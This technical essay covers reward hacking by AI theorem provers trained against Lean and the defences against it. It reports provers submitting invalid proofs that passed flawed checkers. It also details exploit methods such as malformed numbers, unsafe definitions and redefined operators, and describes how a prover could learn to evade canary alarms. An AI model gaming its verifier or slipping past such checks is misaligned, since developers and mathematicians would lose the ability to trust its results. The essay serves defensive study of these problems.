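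These experiments are good evidence about what happens after a prover finds an exploit, but weak evidence about whether it will find one in the kernel. Provers are trained with the same algorithm, and the sudden jump in LongCat-Flash-Prover's pass rate near step 80 fits the general pattern. But the loopholes in these experiments were easy to find, and the models soon found them, whereas a kernel bug could stay undiscovered for the whole run. The runs averaged about 60,000 attempts, and at that length an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would turn up in only about 6% of runs. The simulator would not help predict such a discovery, because it learns from hacks that a detector has already spotted.

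### One exploit for every theorem

Most shortcuts work only on some problems. The `apply?` trick needed a goal that the model could restate in terms of cardinals, and each hard-coded answer works for only one programming problem. A proof of False can be used to prove any statement, so a prover that has learned to write one can use it wherever it gets stuck.

Suppose a prover finds valid proofs for 20 of 1,000 hard statements and uses an exploit to pass 100 others. The exploit raises its pass rate from 2% to 12%, which would look like a breakthrough, but 100 of its 120 accepted proofs, or 83%, are worthless. Even a rare exploit could produce this result. If each problem gets 32 attempts and the exploit appears in one attempt out of 300, the prover will pass about a tenth of the 980 statements it could not validly prove.

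The same cheating does little harm on easier statements. A prover that validly proves 900 of 1,000 statements and cheats on a tenth of the rest has 910 accepted proofs, about 1% of them worthless. Accepted proofs are therefore least trustworthy on hard and open problems, where people also have the least independent reason to believe the result.

Published scores limit how common such a habit can already be. LongCat-Flash-Prover left 58.5% of PutnamBench unsolved, with up to 220 attempts per problem. A prover with a score like that can't be using a proof of False whenever it gets stuck. If LongCat-Flash-Prover knew an exploit that could prove any statement, and was equally likely to use it on any problem, it must have used it in fewer than about one attempt in 400, or its score would have been higher. This estimate would miss a prover that used an exploit only on certain kinds of problem.

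### Who would notice?

GasStationManager objected to training on a checker's verdict mainly because it gives models an incentive to break the checker, and "when they do break the proof checker, we would not be notified". The harness records a success whether the proof is valid or breaks the checker, and nobody reads thousands of proofs per iteration. A surge in the pass rate can reveal the cheating, as it did at Meituan, but DeepSeek published its invalid proofs without noticing.

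GasStationManager suggested mixing canaries, statements that the developers know to be false, into the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the developers know that something is broken without having to understand the proof. If there are ten canaries and the prover cheats on a tenth of the statements it cannot prove, the chance that it cheats on at least one canary is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 50 canaries, the chance is over 99%.

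Rute doubted that a language model would try to prove something blatantly false, so the canaries would have to look plausible. GasStationManager proposed a variant that includes both a statement and its negation and raises an alarm if the checker accepts proofs of both. GasStationManager also warned that developers who discard every model that falls for a canary may end up with models that cheat only on other statements.

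After publication, detection depends on how surprising the result is. Kumar's repository contained a purported disproof of a famous conjecture, and within three days someone had reduced it to a proof of False. An invalid proof of a true and unremarkable lemma would attract far less attention. Max is betting that a flawed proof will fool Lean experts, and he expects this to happen within a year.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that a month later nobody had systematically run the basic tests on that code, although the post gives no reason to expect failures. Hardware can also be an obstacle to checking. The blogger ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided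 a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

Xena rejects the argument that Lean verification means little because kernels have bugs and AIs will hack their rewards. That seems right. The delay in checking OpenAI's papers shows that an invalid proof could go unnoticed for a while, but anyone with the files and a large enough computer can check the proof later. The damage from an exploit that goes unnoticed during training is harder to undo, because the model has already learned from it.

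### Three views of the same record

People who know Lean well disagree about how likely this is. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman take the strongest position in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*: "RL-trained provers will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward." Their evidence, the `apply?` proofs, shows that a trained prover can exploit a flaw it happens to run into, but not that provers will find every such flaw. DeepSeek's and Meituan's provers both trained while the Collatz bug was in Lean's kernel, and there is no published sign that either found it.

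De Moura said in March 2026 that AI companies' systems sometimes try to cheat through implementation bugs. After the Collatz "disproof", he wrote in a comment reproduced by Openwall (2026), a computer security site, that "This is going to keep happening" and that AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels. The bug hunts of that summer support his claim about ability, but people had asked for those exploits. The public evidence that systems try to cheat without being asked consists of cases like DeepSeek's and Meituan's, where the flaw was in the frontend or the harness. AI companies may have seen attempts on the kernel in their own training runs, but none has published one.

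Breitner, who works with de Moura at the organisation that develops Lean, called the worry "theoretical" in December 2026, having seen no AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without an explicit request. Breitner was writing about the kernel, and about agents that sneakily choose an exploit over an honest proof. DeepSeek's prover is an exception only if the Lean claim is read more broadly, since it may have produced invalid proofs unknowingly. Breitner's narrower observation agrees with everything published so far, but it is one person's experience and cannot cover training runs inside AI companies, where such an exploit would be most likely to appear first.

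Rute took a position between these views in December 2025, in Nowak's thread on Lean's forum. Rute wrote that AI systems had so far rarely exploited Lean's quirks to make a bad proof look believable, and considered a true soundness bug the extreme case.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. Trained provers do exploit flaws in the frontend and harness, and strong models can break kernels when asked to. Whether reward alone has ever led a prover to a kernel bug is a separate question, which AI companies could investigate with data they already have. They would need to recheck the rewarded proofs from a large training run with a second kernel and publish how many it rejected.

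## Checking a proof from a source that may cheat

When Lean compiles a file, it also runs programs that the file contains, with all the permissions of whoever started the build. These include tactics, which the file can define, and metaprograms. They run in the same process as the kernel, so they can store a theorem that the kernel never checked or overwrite the kernel's data. In the discussion of Rute's proposal for a better checker, Niels Voss pointed out that a file could even alter the installed copy of Lean to accept certain proofs, and disguise the change as a repair. If the file's author may be hostile, a successful build is therefore weak evidence that its proofs are valid, because the file's code could have tampered with the program that reported the success.

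The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to trick the user or exploit a bug. It counts AI-generated proofs as malicious until someone has reviewed them. That is a sensible default for learned provers, since DeepSeek's model produced invalid proofs without any sign that it meant to deceive.

### From a submitted file to a verdict

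The defence is to keep the submitted code away from everything that decides whether the proof passes:

1. Write the theorem's statement in a trusted file, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. Compile the submission in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and cuts it off from the network.
3. Export the resulting definitions and proof terms as text.
4. Read the text in a fresh process outside the sandbox, and have the kernel check it.
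5. Compare the submitted theorem with the trusted statement, including every definition that the statement uses.
6. Reject the proof if it depends on an axiom outside a fixed list.

Lean's tool comparator automates everything after the first step. The trusted file, which comparator calls the challenge, might contain this:

```lean
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  sorry
```

The submission has to contain a theorem with the same name and a real proof. It may also add any lemmas, definitions and tactics. Suppose it registers multiplication as the addition of natural numbers, the trick Rute used to "prove" that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel will accept its proof, because a × b = b × a is also true, and Lean will print the theorem exactly as it appears in the challenge. But after elaboration the two statements refer to different operations, so the comparison fails. The comparison has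 to include every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly, since a submission could also keep a definition's name and change its contents.

Someone other than the prover has to write the challenge, and everything the challenge imports must be trustworthy too. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on Lean's forum, Voss explains that an ordinary Lean file mixes statements that readers need to trust with proofs that they don't, and that code in the proofs can change what the statements mean. Metamath Zero, a proof assistant designed for use against adversaries, puts statements and proofs in separate files. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers similarly puts new problems through a careful review and uses comparator to check submitted solutions automatically.

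A challenge can also leave a definition for the prover to fill in, for instance when the prover has to find an answer as well as prove it correct. Comparator can then fix the answer's type but not its content. A prover could still give a restatement of the question as its answer, so somebody has to read the answer.

The sandbox protects the later steps as well as the computer, because without it the submitted code could replace the checker or edit the challenge. The Lean Language Reference warns that further checks are meaningless once a malicious build has compromised the system. In January 2026 Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, said in Hanson's thread that comparator's sandbox blocked all network access. He was uneasy, though, that a build could still read and write the special files that programs use to access the computer's devices.

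### What each tool leaves out

Lean's developers and users built these tools one at a time, mostly after someone found a way to cheat. In September 2023 Jannis Limperg published a metaprogram that proved False without leaving a trace in the output of `#print axioms`. According to the history Voss gives in Rute's discussion, some people asked for restrictions on metaprograms, which seemed impractical. Sebastian Ullrich suggested a program that would recheck the stored proofs with the kernel without rerunning any tactics. Voss believes this suggestion inspired lean4checker.

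lean4checker reads the compiled files that Lean produces during a build. With the option `--fresh` it also rechecks everything the file imports, and without it the user can tell it to trust some modules and save time. It catches theorems that a metaprogram stored without a check. The Lean Language Reference recommends it for routine automatic testing, where it deters simple attacks, but not for judging a proof that may be malicious.

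SafeVerify also compares the submission with a reference file and checks its axioms. GasStationManager, who wrote it, had earlier built a website that automatically judged submitted proofs, and people had found ways to cheat it. Voss thinks the cheating may have prompted the tool.

Rute wanted an official version that could reject some valid proofs but never accept an invalid one, and asked Lean's developers to treat any false acceptance as seriously as a kernel bug. Comparator, which appeared in October 2025, largely follows this specification. Its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, shows a sample configuration that names the challenge, the submission, the theorems to check and the permitted axioms. Another setting, off in the sample, adds the independent checker nanoda. Without nanoda, comparator ran only Lean's own kernel, so the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" could go undetected.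 The current command, `lake comparator --paranoid`, runs several kernels.

The command `lake check`, which de Moura announced with Lean 4.35, is easier to use because it needs no challenge. It exports a whole project and rechecks it in a sandbox with leanchecker, a program that contains little besides the official kernel. But without a challenge, it cannot check whether the project proves the intended theorem. For example, it would not flag a project that defines + as multiplication.

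The axiom report from `lake check` is also easy to misread. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a November 2026 post on a website where an AI model writes the Lean proofs, describes a test on a project whose single theorem needed no axioms. `lake check` still listed all three standard axioms, because it reports every axiom used anywhere in the export, including in Lean's own basic library. To find out which axioms a particular theorem depends on, the user still has to run `#print axioms` or give comparator a list of permitted axioms.

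| Tool | What it reads | Does it compare the theorem with a trusted statement? | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| `#print axioms` | Lean's memory, in the process that ran the file | No | Anything that alters the report or bypasses the kernel |
| lean4checker | Compiled files | No | Malformed compiled files, changed statements, extra axioms |
| SafeVerify | Compiled files | Yes | Malformed compiled files |
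| comparator | Exported text | Yes | A bug shared by every kernel it runs, an escape from the sandbox, a wrong challenge |
| `lake check` | Exported text | No | Changed statements, and the same kernel bugs and sandbox escapes |

### A number that did not survive export

Hanson's malformed number, which got past lean4checker and SafeVerify but not comparator, shows why it matters whether a tool reads compiled files or text. Hanson took the integer −4,294,967,296 and had Lean treat its representation in memory as a natural number. Under the kernel's built-in arithmetic, this "number" was neither at most 2⁶³ − 1 nor greater than 2⁶³ − 1, and the "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on that contradiction.

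A compiled Lean file is close to a copy of Lean's memory, and loading it restores the contents, including pointers. The malformed number therefore reached lean4checker and SafeVerify unchanged.

Comparator's exporter wrote the malformed number as 4294967296, which any program reading the digits turns into an ordinary number. That number is smaller than 2⁶³ − 1, so the first of the two claims is now false and the kernel rejects the proof.

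Hanson's proof relied on a definition marked `unsafe`, which SafeVerify was supposed to forbid. But SafeVerify checked for such definitions only after replaying the file through the kernel, and the replay skips them, so the check found none. SafeVerify's maintainer fixed this by moving the check before the replay.

The fix stops Hanson's method but not every attack of this type. Böving called the number a "red herring" because a compiled file whose pointers lead to the wrong parts of memory could probably produce the same result. Böving's other example was the hash code that Lean stores with every expression, a value computed from the expression's contents. The kernel uses these codes when it compares expressions, without checking that they are correct. Böving was almost willing to bet that somebody could exploit a forged code, and suspected that Rocq's kernel had similar weaknesses.

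An attacker can do far less with exported text, because it contains no memory addresses and the program that reads it builds every term afresh from the permitted constructors. The exporter has to load the hostile compiled file, so an attacker might take control of it. But if the sandbox holds, the attacker can only change the exporter's output, which the kernel will still check. Export does not protect against a flaw in how the kernel handles properly built terms, such as the one behind the Collatz "disproof".

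### Should Lean restrict metaprograms?

After the Collatz "disproof", de Moura called the idea of removing or restricting metaprograms "misguided". The frontend is untrusted by design, so soundness cannot depend on it to refuse to build a bad term. Even with a restriction, an attacker could write compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad declarations by itself. Proof terms make this possible because a complete proof can be moved out of the process that produced it and checked in a clean one.

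A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* takes a different view, though not in reply to de Moura. The commenter writes that Lean can execute arbitrary code during compilation and that "this alone makes the whole system unsound", but knew of no holes in the kernel. The commenter blames a lack of effort by Lean's developers, not any fundamental difficulty. In the meantime, the commenter searches AI-written Lean files by hand for custom elaborators, which are code that changes how Lean interprets a file.

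The commenter and de Moura disagree less than they seem to, because they are talking about different systems. The commenter is right about anyone who compiles a hostile file and trusts the result, while de Moura is right about anyone who exports the proof and checks it elsewhere. Comparator does the latter, and a later comment under the same post points to it as the answer.

Isolation does not protect people who read proofs. In Hanson's thread, Vlad Tsyrklevich worried more about break-ins than about false theorems. Reading a Lean proof properly involves opening it in an editor, which runs the proof's code, so even a kernel without bugs would not prevent a break-in. An attacker who broke into one Mathlib reviewer's computer could use it to reach many others. Openwall compares the danger to a software supply-chain attack, since a project that depends on a malicious library may inherit its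 false results. Tsyrklevich wanted a sandbox built into the editor. Böving thought this might come eventually but would take much more work than sandboxing a single command on Linux.

Restrictions on all of Lean would burden its users, because they write their own tactics as metaprograms. A training harness can be stricter, since a prover that cannot define new tactics can still write ordinary proofs.

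### Paying a prover only for valid proofs

A developer who trains a prover could run the full procedure on every attempt. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, objected in the discussion of Rute's proposal that replaying everything suits high-profile results but is too slow for a training loop. The time needed depends heavily on how the harness does the replay. According to de Moura, con-leche, one of the kernels that come with Lean 4.35, checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, or about 800 seconds on one thread. A harness that rechecked all of Mathlib for each of ten million attempts would need about 250 years on one thread, or three months on 1,000 threads.

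Most of that work is unnecessary. Attempts that fail an ordinary compilation earn no reward, so only those that compile need a strict check. If one attempt in ten compiles, the total time falls to 25 years on one thread. Mathlib is the same each time, so a harness could check it once and afterwards check only what the prover added. If that took one second per proof, a million proofs would take less than 12 days on one thread. lean4checker can already skip modules that the user trusts, but it reads compiled files. De Moura lists incremental checking with external checkers among the features that Lean's developers still have to build. Bailey's objection therefore applies to the present tools, but strict checking does not have to take this long.

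Developers can also restrict what the prover writes. Some judges based on SafeVerify reject any file that contains `implemented_by`, the annotation that substitutes compiled code for a definition. A harness could go further by accepting only the body of the proof and inserting it after the trusted statement. This would stop the prover from declaring an axiom or redefining `+` before the theorem. Meituan's comparison of syntax trees also inspects the text of the submission rather than the resulting proof term.

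Filters like these take little effort and block the easiest tricks, but they miss any that nobody anticipated. Rute noted that people had believed a theorem could bypass the kernel only if a metaprogram came before it, until DeepSeek's prover did so with an everyday tactic inside the proof. A filter is therefore useful alongside an exported proof, but a poor substitute for one.

#### Auditing a sample

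In the forum thread on robust training that GasStationManager started in May 2025, Rute proposed two levels of checking. A fast checker would supply the reward, while a stricter one would recheck proofs periodically and examine every result that developers publish. Suppose a share q of the rewarded proofs are invalid and the stricter checker would reject all of them. A random sample of m rewarded proofs then includes at least one invalid proof with probability

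1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one invalid proof, an audit must strictly check about 3/q randomly chosen proofs, where q is the fraction of rewarded proofs that are invalid. If 1% are invalid, 300 checks are enough. If one in a million is invalid, the audit needs three million checks, which may mean checking every rewarded proof.

This kind of audit will catch habitual exploiting but will probably miss the first few exploits. Since a rewarded exploit can spread quickly after a long quiet period, developers should sample every iteration rather than once a month. They can also improve on random sampling. Under GRPO, a proof that is the only success on its problem is reinforced by far the most strongly, and such proofs are relatively few. Rechecking all of them before the model learns from them would cover the cases where a single exploit does the most harm.

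The audit cannot catch a proof that exploits a weakness both checkers share. A second run of Lean's own kernel would accept a proof that exploits a bug in that kernel, so the stricter check has to include other kernels. A proof should earn no reward if a check runs out of time.

#### False statements as alarms

GasStationManager proposed planting false statements, called canaries, among the training problems. Unlike an audit, canaries can reveal an exploit that every available kernel accepts. Rute recalled that a competition for conventional theorem provers starts with a similar soundness test.

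The variant that plants a statement together with its negation does not require anyone to know which of the two is false. It could take little extra computation for a system like AlphaProof, which already tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. But it works best where the prover can validly prove one of the two. A prover that can do so, and that cheats on a tenth of what it can't prove, is caught 10% of the time. If it can prove neither, it is caught only when it cheats on both, which happens 1% of the time.

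Alarms become less reliable when developers train against them. GasStationManager was not sure how realistic this worry was for discarding models that fall for canaries, but a simple example shows how it could happen. Suppose a company trains 100 provers and 20 learn an exploit. Sixteen of them use it on anything they cannot prove, while four use it only on statements that look true. The canaries expose the 16, and the company discards them. Four of the remaining 84 provers still cheat. Discarding the 16 has cut the share of cheats from 20% to about 5%, but the canaries cannot detect the four that remain.

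A penalty for proving a canary would have the same effect within a single training run. The prover could avoid the penalty by cheating less or by learning which statements look planted. Rute doubts that a language model would attempt a blatantly false statement, which suggests that learning to recognize planted statements may be easy.

Using an alarm to find the flaw is safer than using it to select the model. When a canary goes off, the developers can work out how the proof got through, repair the checker, and restart from a version of the model that predates the exploit, as Meituan did after its prover's pass rate surged. The repair also stops the four careful cheats in the example, because they relied on the same exploit. The developers should keep some canaries out of training and use them only to test the finished model.

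If the stricter checker's verdict becomes part of the reward, the prover will train against that checker too. Adding it to the reward is still worthwhile because two checkers are harder to fool than one, but the developers then need a third checker that never affects the reward, so they can detect whether the first two have failed.

#### A second model as judge

GasStationManager also suggested training a second language model to read each accepted proof without access to Lean and estimate the probability that it is valid. A proper scoring rule would set this judge's reward, so that an honest estimate has the highest expected reward. For example, if the judge reports a probability r, its penalty could be (r − 1)² when the proof is valid and r² when it isn't. If its actual estimate is 70%, reporting 0.7 gives the lowest expected penalty.

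The rule is hard to apply because it requires knowing which proofs are valid. If the developers use Lean's verdict as the answer, the judge learns to predict that verdict, including any errors caused by Lean's bugs. They would need a separate set of proofs that they know to be valid or invalid, such as accepted proofs of canaries.

The two 2025 models in GasStationManager's small trial did better when asked to judge only the intermediate claims. They then confirmed the outline of the valid proof that they had wrongly rejected. But they also confirmed the outline of DeepSeek's invalid miniF2F proof, which used `apply?` in place of a proof that the average of m non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean. A judge that reads only outlines cannot notice a missing proof, but these two also overlooked that the Lean statement of this true inequality was false. As Zhu had noticed, the exponent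 1/m used whole-number division, which makes 1/2 equal to 0. For two zeros, the claim becomes 0 ≥ 0⁰, which is false because 0⁰ is 1 in Lean.

#### Which defence should come first

Rute thought that good standards could make exploits rare, because only a small amount of code has to be trusted. GasStationManager agreed that a stricter checker was necessary but expected an arms race. Later events partly support both views. Comparator would have rejected the invalid proofs from DeepSeek's prover, because the submission did not contain the theorem. It would also have rejected those from Meituan's prover, because they changed the theorem or relied on something forbidden. A strict check of the statement, the axioms and the exported proof would therefore have prevented the best-documented cases of cheating during training, so it should come first. The kernel bugs of 2026 showed that such a check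 can fail too, which is the reason to add audits and canaries.

The value of external checkers also depends on what the prover is for. GasStationManager wanted guarantees about programs that people run, and those guarantees depend on Lean's compiler. External checkers cannot confirm calculations made by compiled code, so a developer who allows such calculations in proofs has to rely much more on alarms and manual review.

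### Four questions for an outsider

Someone who reads that an AI has proved a theorem "in Lean" usually had no part in the training and has only a paper and some code. In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, proposed four questions to ask about such code, especially if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the formal statement say the same thing as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
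3. Does it prove the theorem that it states?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Answering the first question requires a person who can read Lean. Buzzard's example is a short statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but lets the numbers be zero. It is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this at once, but some statements depend on many definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

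The company Axiom has published a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully, and thinks the best evidence for them is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false. But it assumes that the proof is valid, and a proof that exploited a kernel bug would be no evidence for the definitions.

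OpenAI's collection of 722 papers shows how much the first question can matter. Of the 290 results that Buzzard counts as having Lean code, about 38, or 13%, have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. (The same post says that around 45% of the papers came with Lean code, which would be about 325.) One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Comparator could confirm the corollary, and a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" might think the conjecture had been confirmed.

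Buzzard addresses the second question by compiling AI-generated code in a sandbox, since the code could in theory delete all of a user's files. Comparator can be used to answer the third question if somebody supplies a trustworthy challenge, and other kernels help with the fourth.

Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. Under Lean 4.36.0, two files no longer compiled, and eight theorems had begun to depend on the axiom of choice, although the pages stated that they did not. Nobody had changed those files. The new release had replaced the proof of a basic fact about equality with one that uses choice. Choice is one of Lean's three standard axioms, so the theorems were still sound, but the change shows why anyone who publishes a checked proof should record the Lean version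 used. After repairs to the files, six kernels accepted all 26.

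## Independent checkers and checkers proved correct

A second kernel helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Developers can aim for this by having several people write kernels separately. They can also prove, once, that a particular kernel never accepts a false theorem. In 2026 Lean's developers and users did both, and in November the proof of the Riemann hypothesis tested both approaches on 17 million lines of code.

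### nanoda, lean4lean and the arena

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean. *Lean4Lean* argued in 2024 that Lean had to bring back external checkers to restore confidence in its soundness, but conceded that there are reasons not to write a truly independent one in Lean. nanoda has its own arithmetic and memory management, and it checks Mathlib in about half the time Lean's kernel takes. Bailey attributes the speed mostly to nanoda having a single job, which allows simpler data structures.

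Joachim Breitner's Lean Kernel Arena opened in January 2026. In late February it had five checkers: Lean's own, nanoda, lean4lean, a deliberately naive kernel and an unfinished one in Python (Breitner, 2026, *Lean Kernel Arena*). By December it had 36, including kernels in COBOL, Fortran, TeX and assembly language. The arena tests each checker on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases. It ranks them by the number of invalid proofs accepted, then by the number of valid proofs rejected, then by speed on Mathlib, and last by the number of tests declined.

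A checker's rank is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. Lean Kernel Arena places lean4lean, which rejects 7 valid proofs but accepts no invalid ones, below a TeX program that declines 50 of the 150 valid proofs and can't check Mathlib at all. The 7 proofs include a large one on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, which lean4lean may reject because of its step limit.

By February, writing the tests had already uncovered faults in both nanoda and lean4lean. In one case, nanoda accepted a declaration labelled "theorem" whose type was not a statement. This was harmless, since nobody could use it to prove False, but Breitner wanted it changed because checker authors have little to rely on as a specification except the official kernel. Bailey changed it within half an hour. Even a careful author who treats the official kernel as the specification may reproduce its mistakes.

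### How often two checkers fail together

Suppose kernel A accepts an invalid proof with probability a, and kernel B with probability b. If their errors are independent, both accept it with probability ab. With a and b at 1%, that is one invalid proof in 10,000, and six such kernels would all accept only one in a trillion. Without the assumption of independence, the formula is

Pr(both accept) = a × Pr(B accepts, given that A accepts).

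The second factor can be much larger than b. Say that a tenth of A's wrong acceptances come from code that B's author copied. B then accepts those as well, and the joint rate is

0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.11%,

eleven times the independent figure. A third kernel with the same copied code would only bring it down to 0.10%. lean4lean inherited the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" in this way.

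Checkers written in different languages can also fail on the same proofs. In the arena, a Rust checker called nanoclo accepts 2 of the 97 invalid proofs, and a C++ checker called lazylean accepts those 2 and one more. If each checker's errors fell at random, the chance that lazylean's three would include both of nanoclo's would be about 1 in 1,550. The two proofs concern the computation rules of recursors, and six checkers in all accept one of them. These checkers are weaker than nanoda and Lean's kernel, which accept no invalid proofs in the suite. People also write the tests around known bugs, so the 97 are not a random sample. Still, some parts of Lean's logic are evidently easy to get wrong, and separate authors get them wrong in the same way.

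The 36 checkers are not all independent, since some are versions of others, such as con-ron and con-ron-stream, or nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran. The Fortran version accepts both of the invalid proofs that nanoclo accepts, and four more.

The bugs of summer 2026 give a rough estimate of the second factor for the pair that matters most, Lean's kernel and nanoda. Five of the eight soundness bugs survived export, or probably did. The version of nanoda at the time accepted an exploit for two of those five, counting the Collatz proof, which also needed a bug in nanoda. Two out of five is far above 1%, though five cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

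Using different checkers works best against arithmetic errors, since two separately written number routines would have to return the same wrong answer for the error to go unnoticed. The checker nanoda caught a bug of this kind in 2022.

All these figures describe proofs that go wrong by accident. A prover rewarded only when both kernels accept is searching for proofs that both wrongly accept. Over a long training run, even a joint failure as rare as 1 in 10,000 attempts would soon turn up. Protection against a skilled attacker depends on whether any such proof exists, and hardly at all on the rates a and b.

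Suppose each kernel has a 30% chance of containing an exploitable gap, independently of the others. The chance that two kernels both have one is then 9%, and the chance that six all do is 0.07%. These are upper limits on the chance that an attacker can get a false proof past every kernel, because the same proof has to pass them all. If a proof uses kernel A's bug in one step and kernel B's bug in the next, both kernels reject it, since each rejects the step that relies on the other's bug. The attacker needs an invalid step that both accept. Finding one is much harder than breaking one kernel, so more kernels do help against an attacker, though by far less than one in a trillion suggests.

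### What con-leche's theorem says

Breitner thought the real fix was a checker proved never to accept a false statement. Waiting for lean4lean to be verified seemed too slow, since that project also has to prove the missing theory about Lean's types. Breitner instead had Claude write con-leche, a kernel written in Lean, along with its proof, under what de Moura calls Breitner's "heavy supervision".

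The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is a list of declarations (definitions, inductive types, and theorems with their proofs). In the model, as in Carneiro's older consistency proof for Lean, types become sets and False becomes the empty set, so no accepted environment can contain a proof of False.

Unlike the older proof, which covers the rules on paper, con-leche's theorem is about a program. If the program lacked a check like the one missing from Lean's kernel in July, it would accept the Collatz exploit, an environment with no model. The theorem would then be false, and an honest attempt to prove it would get stuck at the missing check.

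Because the theorem is about sets, not Lean's typing rules, con-leche can safely accept some things that Lean's kernel rejects. An example is the pair of functions from `Nat` to `Unit` described earlier, which are the same function when interpreted as sets. Con-leche accepts an arena corner case that appears to be of this kind, while Lean's kernel and nanoda reject it.

The theorem does not guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof. A program that declined every proof would also satisfy the theorem, and con-leche declines 6 of the 150 valid proofs in the arena.

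The guarantee adds no work at run time because the code is proved correct once, for all runs, whereas Breitner's abandoned prototype had to justify every step of every run. According to de Moura, con-leche executes 69% as many instructions as the official kernel on Mathlib. In the arena's current round, it needs 17 minutes of computing time on Mathlib, half as much as Lean's kernel.

### What con-ron adds

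con-leche's theorem is about Lean source code, so it does not cover bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime, such as the overflowing reference count.

Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The result, con-ron, comes with a proof that it follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The proof uses Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean. If con-ron accepts an environment, con-leche's algorithm would accept it too, so the theorem about models also applies to con-ron.

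De Moura argues that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both Lean's and Rust's compiler or runtime, so running both checkers gives strong protection. This is a better case for independence than two hand-written kernels usually offer, because the theorem covers any logic that con-leche and con-ron share, and the parts it leaves out come mostly from separate projects. The separation is incomplete, though, since Lean's standard toolchain compiles through Clang, which uses LLVM, the same compiler back end that Rust normally uses.

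### What still has to be right

Kang and Kim observe that a proof of safety moves the risk elsewhere without removing it completely. For con-leche, the remaining risk lies in the following places:

- **The set theory.** The theorem assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent.
- **The theorem's own statement.** Claude wrote the proof, so somebody has to read what it proves, including the definition of a model, as with any other AI-written Lean proof.
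- **The compiler and runtime.** Running con-ron as well reduces this risk. De Moura also wants to verify parts of Lean's compiler.
- **The hardware.** A processor or memory fault can change a verdict. Repeating the run on another machine makes an accidental fault unlikely to matter.
- **The kernel that checked the proof.** Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's theorem, although doubts about that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche.

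The dependence on the official kernel is less circular than it looks. Con-leche's own code can make it accept a false theorem only if that code has a bug and the official kernel missed an error in con-leche's consistency proof. A prover that submits new theorems cannot influence that proof, which is fixed and which anyone can recheck with any kernel.

The arena has made such rechecking routine. One of its tests is a 669-megabyte export from the con-leche project, which nanoda, lean4lean, con-ron and con-leche itself all accept. If the export includes the consistency proof, as its size suggests, nanoda's acceptance is valuable evidence for the proof because nanoda shares neither code nor runtime with Lean's kernel. con-leche's acceptance is much weaker evidence, since an unsound con-leche might accept a bad proof of its own soundness.

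### The limit that Gödel set

Nobody can remove the assumption about set theory by proving it in Lean. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with mechanically checkable proofs and a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If Lean proved con-leche's theorem with no assumptions, and con-leche could check everything Lean can prove, Lean would have proved its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own consistency.

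A system can prove that a weaker one is consistent. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) formally proves in Lean's type theory that ZF, the standard set theory without the axiom of choice, is consistent. The proof needs two of Lean's universes above Prop and only one assumption, that every statement is either true or false. With more universes, Lean can prove the consistency of ZFC with any particular number of inaccessible cardinals. It can't prove this for all numbers at once, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. A theorem about environments with any number of universes needs the result for all numbers.

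In practice, this assumption is the least worrying item on the list, because the bugs of 2026 were in code. If the logic is consistent, every Π₁ statement it proves is true, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this form.

### Simpler logics

Developers of other proof assistants have made verification easier by giving the kernel less to do. HOL Light, a proof assistant by John Harrison, has a core of about 400 lines. Its types cannot contain terms, so it has no types like `Vec Nat (2 + 3)`, and the kernel never has to evaluate terms to compare two types. HOL Light constructs inductive types outside the kernel.

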